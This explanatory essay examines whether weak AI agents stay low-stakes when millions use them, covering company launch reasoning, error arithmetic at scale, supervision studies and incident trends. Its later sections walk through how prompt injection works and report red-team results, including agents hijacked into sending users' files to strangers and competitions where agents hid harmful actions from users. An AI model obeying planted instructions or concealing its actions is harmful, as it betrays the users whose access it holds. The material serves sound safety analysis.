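# Are weak AI agents low-stakes when millions of people use them?

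## What did AI companies mean by releasing agents while the stakes are low?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, sending or paying, towards a user's goal. AI companies began releasing general-purpose agents in late 2024 and early 2025, when the agents were slow and failed most of the tasks in a standard test. The companies reasoned that nobody can make a new technology safe without watching people use it, and that they should start watching before the technology can do much damage. This reasoning leaves open whether an agent that performs poorly is also a small risk once millions of people use it on their own accounts.

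A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can take actions itself, such as sending a rude email that a chatbot's user could have deleted. Both usually run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which companies build many products. On 22 October 2024, the AI company Anthropic gave one such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a skill called computer use and opened the skill to software developers as a public beta. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) lists DoorDash, Canva and Replit among the firms already trying it.

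To let a model use a computer, a developer sets up software through which the model can control the machine, and gives it a task, such as copying supplier details from a spreadsheet into a web form. The software sends the model a screenshot. The model works out how many pixels the cursor has to move, across and down, to reach the right button, and returns a command to move, click or type. The software then sends another screenshot, and the process repeats until the form is complete. Because the model sees only a series of stills, it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. Anthropic wrote in *Developing a computer use model* that it had trained the skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the model generalised.

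It still worked badly. On OSWorld, a test of real computer tasks with results checked by scripts, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time. The next-best system managed under 8%, and people score about 72%. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the release's technical report, says the score rose to 22% when testers allowed 50 steps per task instead of 15. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, the model clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. Nobody was hurt, but the action was irreversible.

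A "weak" model can be one well below the best of its time, or one too limited to carry out complicated harm. In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best available model at operating a computer from screenshots, so it was weak only in the second sense. Anthropic's case for releasing it depended on those limits.

### The argument, and the safety level behind it

The case runs roughly as follows.

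1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use included, needs only the safeguards of AI Safety Level 2, the second step on Anthropic's scale of precautions for increasingly dangerous models.
2. Future models will need Level 3 or Level 4 safeguards because they will present catastrophic risks, and computer use might make those risks worse.
3. Computer use brings safety problems of its own, and releasing it lets the company and its customers start on them.
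4. So it is probably better to introduce computer use now than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

Anthropic wrote that releasing early meant grappling with safety issues "before the stakes are too high". Its main example was prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page, email or file for instructions. Any agent that reads pages from the open internet will face this problem, however capable its model is. Releasing early seems sound for this reason, because a company that first faces prompt injection with a model that could also help someone build a weapon has to solve two problems at once.

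Anthropic's argument depends on two unstated premises. What developers learn from a limited model has to carry over to a stronger one, and the harm done while they learn has to be tolerable. The safety level is the only item in the list that supports the second premise, so it matters what that level measured.

The scale that Anthropic (2023) first published measured catastrophic risk, defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Level 2 model does not yet pose such a risk, though it shows early signs of the abilities involved. For example, it might give information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the revised version in force when computer use launched, required stronger safeguards if a model could significantly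 help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Advanced cyberattacks were on a watch list. Fraud and misinformation fell under a separate usage policy that customers agree to.

Anthropic assessed computer use along the same lines. It reasoned that clicking and typing would not help much with weapons unless the model also had the relevant knowledge. Novices who need an agent to run hacking tools for them probably lack the expertise for an extreme attack. Operating a screen also did not seem necessary for the software-engineering skill that the company tests as an early sign of dangerous autonomy. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't cover how often the agent would make everyday mistakes, such as paying the wrong bill.

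An AI agent can do serious harm without causing a catastrophe. One that cost each of a hundred million people $100 would do $10 billion of damage, still far short of the hundreds of billions that would count as catastrophic. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that releasing Level 2 models still posed legal, ethical and "trust and safety" risks, the industry's term for abuse of a product. The company has rewritten its policy several times since, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still a framework for catastrophic risks.

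Anthropic also acknowledged smaller harms in its launch documents. It wrote that its main concerns about computer use were present-day ones, because the tool mainly made it easier for a model to apply skills it already had. It warned that computer use might offer a new route for familiar threats such as spam, misinformation and fraud. The company's testers identified a few specific abuses, including opening accounts in bulk and getting around age checks, but the company considered none of them imminent. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks, run the agent on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks, even though the product was at the second-lowest safety level.

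Two weeks before the US elections of November 2024, Anthropic also wrote that computer use was neither advanced enough nor able to operate at a large enough scale to raise risks above those of existing capabilities. This was probably right, because the tool was slow and open only to developers, and anyone who wanted to flood a social network already had cheaper ways to do it. But Anthropic was writing about election misuse of one tool at one date. It would take a separate argument to apply the same judgement to accidents in users' own accounts, or to a later product with a mass audience.

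### Did OpenAI make the same claim?

Under its general doctrine of iterative deployment, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases each system, learns from how people use it, and applies those lessons to make the next one safer. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's own account of how it came to this view. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, an early text model, over fears of malicious use, but later decided that treating current systems that way was more cautious than their power warranted.

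The best-known remark about releasing AI while the stakes are low comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview at the TED conference in April 2025. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI, safety and power*, he described the company's method as "Getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". He was talking about OpenAI's systems in general, and immediately added that agents would bring a whole category of new problems. Minutes later he treated agents as an exception, calling them the most consequential safety challenge so far because a mistake by an AI with access to a person's computer and information is "much higher stakes".

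In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used its own web browser to order groceries or book tickets, only to US subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro plan. The company wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it was "starting small" and would widen access once it was confident of the product's safety and usability at scale. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rates the risk of catastrophe as Low for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and Medium for persuasion. But the company also considered ordinary mistakes, which it said could range in severity from a typo in an email to a large sum transferred to the wrong party. OpenAI advised its outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real-world harm, so in some cases they demonstrated attacks with mock websites or emails. The company acknowledged that their findings might miss the worst cases, and gave this as its reason for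 a limited release that it could monitor closely.

Six months later, in July 2025, OpenAI launched the successor, ChatGPT agent, to a larger group of paying customers, and did not call the stakes low. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says that safeguards reduced the risk significantly, but that the agent's extra tools and "broader user reach" made its overall risk profile higher. As a precaution, OpenAI also began treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so its main agent no longer ran on a model with a Low rating for weapons.

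### Lower than later, or low?

Anthropic described the stakes as not yet too high, and Altman described them as relatively low. Both phrases compare the present with a more dangerous future. That comparison is easy to accept for catastrophic risks, because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon is less dangerous than one that can. It is uncertain for everyday mistakes, since a better model presumably makes fewer of them. Even where the comparison holds, it does not follow that the stakes are low, because agents can be less dangerous this year than next and already need strong precautions.

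On its face, the companies' argument does not need the absolute claim. Anthropic's conclusion compares introducing computer use now with introducing it later, and the comparative claim is enough for that. But a company can start early in several ways. It can limit an agent to a few thousand developers for a year, test it on dummy accounts, or release it to everyone next month. To choose among these, the company has to know how much harm a wide release would do in the meantime and how much more it would learn from ten million users than from ten thousand. Knowing that a later start would be worse does not help it estimate either.

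Neither company began with a mass release, and neither claimed in its launch documents that an agent's mistakes would be trivial. The absolute reading is mostly one that others can take from the phrase, or that a company can gradually adopt if it keeps the same justification as its audience grows.

### Three measures of stakes

AI companies seem to have meant something close to the definition of "low-stakes" that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in *Low-stakes alignment*, an essay on how to train AI systems to behave as people want. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave poorly for a while when circumstances change, but the developers correct it before anything irreversibly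 bad happens.

Christiano also expressed the idea as a formula. In it, ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can deploy a retrained version. The product ρk is the most damage the system could do before they correct it. Over T decisions, the goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved system, to be at most a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. The guarantee is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

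Deployment scale, meaning the number of users, actions and products that depend on a model, increases k. Christiano's formula has one stream of decisions, whereas an agent with many users makes many decisions at the same time. If N users each have it take d actions a day, and a fix takes L days, then k is N × d × L. With a thousand times as many users, k is a thousand times as large, even if a fix takes no longer. The product ρk is an upper bound, reached only if every one of those decisions goes as badly as it can, but it can be large even if ρ is tiny. Christiano similarly pointed out that a situation can be very risky even when every individual decision is low-stakes, because it can deteriorate slowly, in many small pieces that nobody understands.

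So the stakes of an agent can mean at least three quantities:

- the worst single event, or the most harm that one action or task can do;
- the total harm, added up over all uses in some period;
- the loss at one time, meaning what many users could lose together before the company notices a fault and stops it.

Anthropic's safety level is a judgement about the worst single event, with the bar set at catastrophe.

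The three can differ even in ordinary cases. OpenAI used the example of an agent that buys the wrong pair of shoes, which inconveniences and frustrates the buyer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people each have an agent place one order a week, that one order in a hundred is wrong, and that a wrong order costs $10 in return postage. The worst single event is a $10 loss, but the total is 100,000 wrong orders and $1 million a week, or $52 million a year. Now suppose that a model update makes the agents misread size menus, so that every order is wrong, and the company takes two days to find and fix the fault. About 2.9 million orders fail and users lose about $29 million in total, though still no more than $10 per order.

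The measures also seem to need different remedies. If the company had sent the update to a tenth of its users first, the two-day loss would have been about $3 million, but ordinary errors would still have cost $52 million a year. Unlike the shoes, a large bank transfer to the wrong party could ruin one person and, if such errors are rare enough, add little to the total.

### What has changed since 2024

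The leading agents soon stopped fitting the description "too limited to do complicated harm". OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* reports that Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, more than double the 14.9% of three months earlier. On 1 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results on a repaired version of the test, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The repairs and a more generous limit of 100 steps make that score only loosely comparable with the 14.9%, but the increase is far too large for them to explain.

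The big consumer agents now run on strong models. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Meta's personal agent Muse, which can send email and look for deals on a user's behalf, launched in September 2026 on a model named Muse Spark. That month, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) compared the newest version of the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented the model of that name as a frontier model for personal and professional agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model with state-of-the-art computer use for subscribers on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. When one of these agents goes wrong, the incident is evidence about scale or the access users gave it, and only rarely about weak models.

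Weaker models remain in use alongside stronger ones, largely because they are cheap. On the day it announced computer use, Anthropic also announced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and faster model that it recommended for user-facing products. When OpenAI moved Operator to its stronger o3 model in May 2025, it kept the version for outside developers on the older GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025). Much smaller models can also operate a computer. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, an unofficial leaderboard, lists several from 2026 with eight or nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that score between about 42% and 52%. These models are weak by 2026 standards, but on these scores they are better at using a computer than the agent Anthropic released in 2024.

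## How do rare mistakes add up across millions of users?

Of the three measures of stakes, total harm is the easiest to write as a formula. Over any given period,

expected harm = users × actions per user × chance of a harmful error × average loss per error.

A more reliable model is less likely to make an error each time it is used, but more users mean more chances for error. If a company halves its agent's error rate while its user base grows tenfold, the expected harm is five times as large. This average is the same whether errors come one at a time or all at once, but failures with a shared cause would make some days far worse than others.

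A hypothetical agent with 10 million users, each of whom has it perform 5 actions a day, would take 50 million actions a day. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents, it would take 400,000 irreversible actions a day. If it got 1 in 1,000 of those wrong, which is an invented figure, it would make 400 irreversible mistakes a day. That is 146,000 a year, or about one for every 68 users.

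The risk looks negligible to any one user, because a person who used the agent every day would encounter an irreversible mistake once every 68 years on average. Across all its users, however, the company has a new case every three or four minutes. If the mistakes are independent, the daily count will fall between 360 and 440 on about 19 days out of 20, so the company faces a steady and predictable flow of harm.

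The cost depends heavily on the last factor. At $20 per mistake, the yearly loss is about $2.9 million. If 1% of the mistakes cost $10,000 instead, those 1,460 cases alone would add $14.6 million and bring the total to about $17.5 million. If one mistake in 10,000 also cost $1 million, about fifteen events a year would nearly double that total, so an estimate based on the typical $20 loss would miss most of the harm.

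Even so, many mistakes don't necessarily add up to a catastrophe. A loss of $17.5 million is less than 0.02% of what Anthropic counted as catastrophic. The company could refund every user in the example at a cost of $1.75 per customer per year, though a refund would not undo an email sent by mistake.

The same arithmetic supports part of the companies' case for releasing agents early and narrowly. With 10,000 users instead of 10 million, the agent would make about 146 irreversible mistakes a year, costing about $17,500 in total. That is enough to study the $20 mistakes, but only one or two would be $10,000 ones. Laboratory testing doesn't help much with these either. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than 8 irreversible mistakes per million actions, the rate in the example, a tester would need to watch about 375,000 actions without seeing one. A small release can therefore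 teach a company a lot about common errors at little cost, but the rare expensive ones may become visible only once millions of people are exposed to them.

### How often did a real consumer agent get things wrong?

Before adding safeguards to the first version of Operator, OpenAI tested it on 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The agent ran on a model built from GPT-4o and was weak by the standards of 2026. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those five, the agent emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, twice removed the labels from a batch of emails, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Most of these errors would cost the user $20 or less, but the wrong medication date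 could put someone in hospital.

OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%. If the reduction applied evenly, around one task in 200 would still end in an irreversible or possibly severe mistake. If ten million users each gave such an agent one task a week, it would make about 7,000 of these mistakes a day, compared with 400 in the illustrative example. This estimate is rough because five errors in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. But it is evidence that a weak model's error rate can raise the total number of such mistakes, even when the model is too limited to do anything spectacular.

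In a test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. After Operator moved to the stronger o3 model, OpenAI reported 94%, and 100% for the financial transactions in the test. The increase from 92% to 94% means a quarter fewer cases in which the agent goes ahead without asking. Whether a confirmation prevents a mistake also depends on the user reading it, and the best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic.

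### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined agents on the company's public API, which outside developers use to run Claude models in their own products, and in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. From the API, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a piece of code or sending a message. In Claude Code, it can follow sessions from start to finish.

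Claude did the classifying. For each API call, it read the instructions and conversation that came with the call, scored the action's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data, for privacy reasons, but checked the classifications against internal data where they could. They found that:

- 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval;
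- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These numbers are reassuring, but the second is an upper bound because Claude sometimes judged that a human was involved when none was, for example when the agent was processing a message that a person had written. When it judged that no human was involved, it was nearly always right. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, probably because people don't want to approve a long series of steps one by one.

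None of the three shares is an error rate. Anthropic measured how many actions a user could not undo, but not how many of those were wrong, so the 1 in 1,000 in the example is invented. The published shares also don't show how many irreversible actions had neither a safeguard nor a person watching, though most of the lasting harm would presumably come from that group.

In the Claude Code data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Part of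 the rise in automatic approval may be because the product requires manual approval by default and people take time to change their settings.

Stepping in later is a sensible way to supervise reversible work. If the agent writes a bad function, the user can stop it and restore the old one. But once an email has gone out, it is too late to interrupt, and only approval in advance could have stopped it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the top 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause, and people seem to have been giving the agent more autonomy.

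### Why consumer agents may look different

Nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can test an agent's work before they release it and can usually go back to an earlier version. People whose agents book flights and answer messages have fewer chances to test the work first or undo it afterward.

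The sampling method probably widens the gap. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, a coding task with 200 file edits counts 200 times as much as a task with one action. The share of *tasks* that include an irreversible step could therefore be far above 0.8%. If 5% of a consumer agent's actions were irreversible, and the rest of the example stayed the same, there would be 2,500 mistakes a day instead of 400, and one user in 11 would be affected by one each year.

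Other limitations could make the numbers too high or too low. Some of the riskiest actions in the sample were probably security tests, and some financial trades may have been simulated. Customers may also have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. All the agents ran on Claude models, and the headline shares combine them, so the study provides evidence about scale and access but not about whether weak models do more harm.

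The share of irreversible actions also depends on more than the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents and found that what people can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved. For the same task, the same model can be set up to leave a draft for its user to check or to send the message itself. A company can therefore reduce or increase lasting harm without changing the model.

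Companies and users can also change the number of actions per user. Five a day is modest. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and an agent can take many actions in that time.

### Can the rate fall while the total rises?

It apparently did between 2023 and 2025, at least for AI in general. AI has no equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, builds one index of incidents and another of usage, sets both to 1 in 2023, and compares their growth.

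The incident index averages four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press reports;
- OpenAI's disclosures, including notices it received under EU law and content it reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children;
- Anthropic's disclosures, including the number of accounts it banned;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI.

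The usage index combines the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts double to offset the weight of the consumer figures.

By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, both relative to 2023. Incidents had roughly doubled each year, while usage had grown by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage had therefore fallen by about 80%, but total incidents had still nearly quadrupled. The rate would have had to fall by about 95% to keep the total at its 2023 level.

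The 80% figure depends on which data series are included. Leaving out each series in turn gives ratios between 11.2% and 30.9%. When two at a time are also left out, 44 of the 45 combinations in all show a clear fall, but these are not 44 independent confirmations, because the combinations reuse the same few series. The exception leaves out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so it relies only on the companies' disclosures, which have hardly any data for 2023. The long-run decline therefore depends on press coverage and litigation, and neither directly measures how often AI goes wrong.

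The improvement was much smaller where incidents and usage could be compared at a single company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. Even this drop is hard to interpret, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations, and a banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented.

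The index also consists mostly of incidents other than agents' mistakes, including lawsuits over copyright and defamation and users' attempts to misuse chatbots. The usage figures come largely from chatbots too. Trout and colleagues describe the result as directional. Usage probably grew much faster than *recorded* incidents, but that doesn't show that agents' reliability improved by 80%.

The index also leaves out the last factor in the formula, the average loss. According to the same report, the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to the wrongful-death suits of 2025. A few extreme cases don't show how the average loss changed. But a fivefold rise would have cancelled the whole improvement in the rate, and total harm would have grown about as fast as usage.

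### Would people have made the same mistakes?

People also send emails to the wrong address and order the wrong size of shoe. If a user would have done the task anyway, the harm the agent adds is its expected loss minus the user's, which is negative when the agent is more careful than the user. In the illustrative example, if people doing the same tasks themselves would have made 800 irreversible mistakes a day, the agent's 400 would be an improvement.

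This seems to be the right comparison for someone deciding whether to delegate a task. thezvi applied it to Operator, arguing that confirmations reduce the time a user saves but should let them avoid important mistakes at least as well as they would working alone. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not report how often people make mistakes on the same 100 tasks. Most measured comparisons come from programming.

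*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared how often AI agents and people propose "breaking changes" to Python software. A breaking change can stop other programs from working with the code, for instance by renaming a function that they call. The researchers wrote a tool to detect potential breaking changes and ran it on changes that agents and people had proposed to public projects. It flagged 3.45% of the agents' 23,333 file changes and 7.40% of the humans' 36,991, so by this measure the agents made errors less than half as often.

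The result reverses for maintenance work. When agents reorganised existing code, the tool flagged 6.72% of their changes, against 4.36% for people. For routine upkeep, the figures were 9.35% and 4.95%. This matters here because working on someone's existing inbox or calendar is arguably more like maintenance than writing something new.

The two groups' tasks were not matched either. Human proposals contained about 36 relevant file changes on average and agent proposals about 5, so people were probably taking on larger jobs. The tool also flags changes to functions that no other program uses. Breaking changes are only one kind of fault, and Ferdous and colleagues cite an analysis by the company CodeRabbit that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human code. Their own results cover five products, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and do not separate strong models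 from weak ones.

A second comparison, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), is less favourable to agents. It covered 33,596 proposals from agents and 6,618 from people. Projects later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes (building blocks of a program) that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. This suggests that less of the agents' work lasted, though removal doesn't prove there was a mistake, because programmers also delete code that has served its purpose.

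Outside programming, the trade site PPC Land reported on a study in which Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues gave 48 people and four agent systems the same 16 work tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents worked 88% faster but with significant gaps in quality. Using the same tasks makes the test fairer, though lower-quality work is not necessarily harmful. None of these studies measured how often people and agents make irreversible mistakes in personal accounts.

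Agents can make fewer mistakes per task than their users and still cause more total harm, because they change how many tasks get done. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per task as its user, but takes on ten times as many tasks, makes five times as many mistakes. The extra tasks may well be worth doing, but nobody would have attempted them without the agent, so the mistakes in them don't replace mistakes a human would have made.

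### What happens to the counts when people don't report mistakes?

Public records contain only a fraction of what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues searched two large databases of AI incidents and compared the entries with "agent" in the title. One database had 20 and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two databases were independent samples, the full number of such incidents would be about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53, whereas the two together contain 30. The estimate is crude because both databases rely on press coverage, which biases it downward, and an incident may have a different title in each, which biases it upward. It also doesn't cover mistakes that never reach the press.

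Most mistakes probably go unreported. A person who loses $20 to a wrong order is unlikely to tell a journalist, and one whose agent removed some email labels may not notice for months. Companies know more but have reasons to keep quiet. The public learned of several mishaps with Meta's Muse, an agent with more than 10 million downloads, only because Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) drew on internal company posts. The agent in the illustrative example would make more mistakes in less than two days than the 695 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection.

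Underreporting always makes the recorded total too low, but it distorts a trend only if the share of incidents that people report changes over time. Trout and colleagues suspect that this share is shrinking, because individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If the share halved between 2023 and 2025, the true incident rate fell by about 60% instead of 80%, and the true number of incidents rose more than sevenfold instead of nearly fourfold. Growing underreporting would therefore weaken the evidence that AI has become more reliable and strengthen the evidence that total incidents have grown.

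## Is an agent safer because its model is weak?

An agent needs no great skill to email the wrong person, so a weak model does not prevent the everyday mistakes that add up across millions of users. It does prevent some much worse things. "Weak" can describe three different properties of an agent:

- its ability to carry out complicated harm, such as breaking into a company's network;
- its reliability on ordinary tasks, such as booking the right flight;
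- its resistance to manipulation by people other than its user.

The ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their first agents mostly measured the ability to do complicated harm. An agent is safer when it has little of that ability, but more dangerous when it has little reliability or resistance.

A weak agent is much less likely to cause complicated harm, because such harm takes many steps and the agent has to get nearly all of them right. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the agent can't recover from an error. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the attack about 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. But some harm can take only one step, such as paying the wrong account or running a program from an untrusted website, and the weaker agent would still complete that step 80% of the time.

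The same arithmetic makes a weak agent bad at long useful tasks, and a task that fails halfway can be worse than one that never starts. For example, an agent might cancel a flight and then fail to book the replacement.

Stronger models are generally more reliable, but reliability doesn't rise in step with general ability. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes internal tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was better at reasoning. Both had trouble with small targets such as checkboxes. Trout and colleagues likewise conclude that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their consistency, robustness and predictability.

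### How does prompt injection work?

An agent most needs to resist manipulation when it reads text written by strangers. Suppose a user asks it to find a tomato soup recipe and email them a shopping list.

1. The agent opens a cooking website.
2. The site's owner has added a line of small grey text asking AI assistants to put a rubber duck on every shopping list.
3. The agent's software passes the page to the model along with the user's request, as one long input.
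4. The model has to work out from context which parts of this input are instructions from its user, and it mistakes the line about the duck for one of them.
5. The agent emails the user a list of tomatoes, onions and one rubber duck.

The agent used access that the user had given it, so nobody had to break into the account. It could have used the same access to forward a private document to a stranger.

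The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the harmful version agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces it to an old problem in computer security, the failure to clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Anthropic warns that planted instructions can take the form of hidden text, manipulated images or deceptive buttons. By default, it adds classifiers to its official computer-use tool, which are programs that look for such instructions.

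It isn't obvious whether a stronger model should be better at resisting instructions planted by a stranger. It is probably better at working out who wrote what and what the user would want. But it is also better at following instructions, including planted ones, and more able to carry them out.

### How much do repeated attempts matter?

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

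1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores a planted message once will often ignore it again, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula implies. If all the attempts succeeded or failed together, 100 tries would be no better than one. Attackers can also change their approach after a failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, while companies can notice an attack and block it.

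CAISI tried to get an agent to carry out five malicious tasks and measured how repeated attempts affected the success rate. The agent ran the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with which Anthropic had launched computer use. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

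The gap probably arises because some tasks were much harder to induce than others. In a hypothetical case where attacks had a 71% chance of working per attempt on four of the tasks and no chance on the fifth, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. The same average can therefore include attacks that nearly always work after enough attempts and attacks that never work.

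If a million agents read a page whose planted text works 0.5% of the time, about 5,000 of them will follow it on average. As with ordinary mistakes, this average is the same whether or not the agents fail independently.

### How well have models resisted?

In early 2025, CAISI published one of the first government tests of this kind. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had held back.

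The model was the same in both measurements. A company that had tested it only with old attacks would have greatly overestimated its resistance.

CAISI also frequently got the agent to run programs from untrusted addresses, send users' files to strangers and email deceptive links to the users' contacts. So even if a model is too limited to do complicated harm, an attacker could use it to do serious damage to one person if the agent had access to that person's computer and email.

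Later that spring, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger public test, a month-long competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated situations. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its rules over 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly. The models were worse at resisting the kind of attack that matters most for agents, instructions planted in outside data, which succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attempts made directly in the chat.

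Gray Swan then reran a selection of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attempt produced violations in 20% to 60% of the situations, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user in its final message. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent at these rates, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of success against Opus, but only 8 against Gemini.

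These rates are probably higher than an ordinary criminal's success rate per attempt, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

The rates were in a similar range in Gray Swan's newest competition, in November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, lists 5.7 million attempts on the latest models, of which 2.8% succeeded. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own rules, as well as prompt injections.

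### Does a stronger model resist better?

Attacks succeeded slightly more often, on average, against weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model with the model's score on a hard science test and found a correlation of −0.31. (A value of −1 would mean that attack success fell in a perfect straight line as scores rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 models. By a standard calculation, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29.

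Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar result with their benchmark, *INFUSE*. They gave agents long command-line tasks and planted malicious instructions in files, program output and other places the agents would read. Across 26,220 runs without defences, on 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The success rate against a model had a correlation of −0.28 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. Both estimates suggest that stronger models are more resistant, but differences in test scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success in either study.

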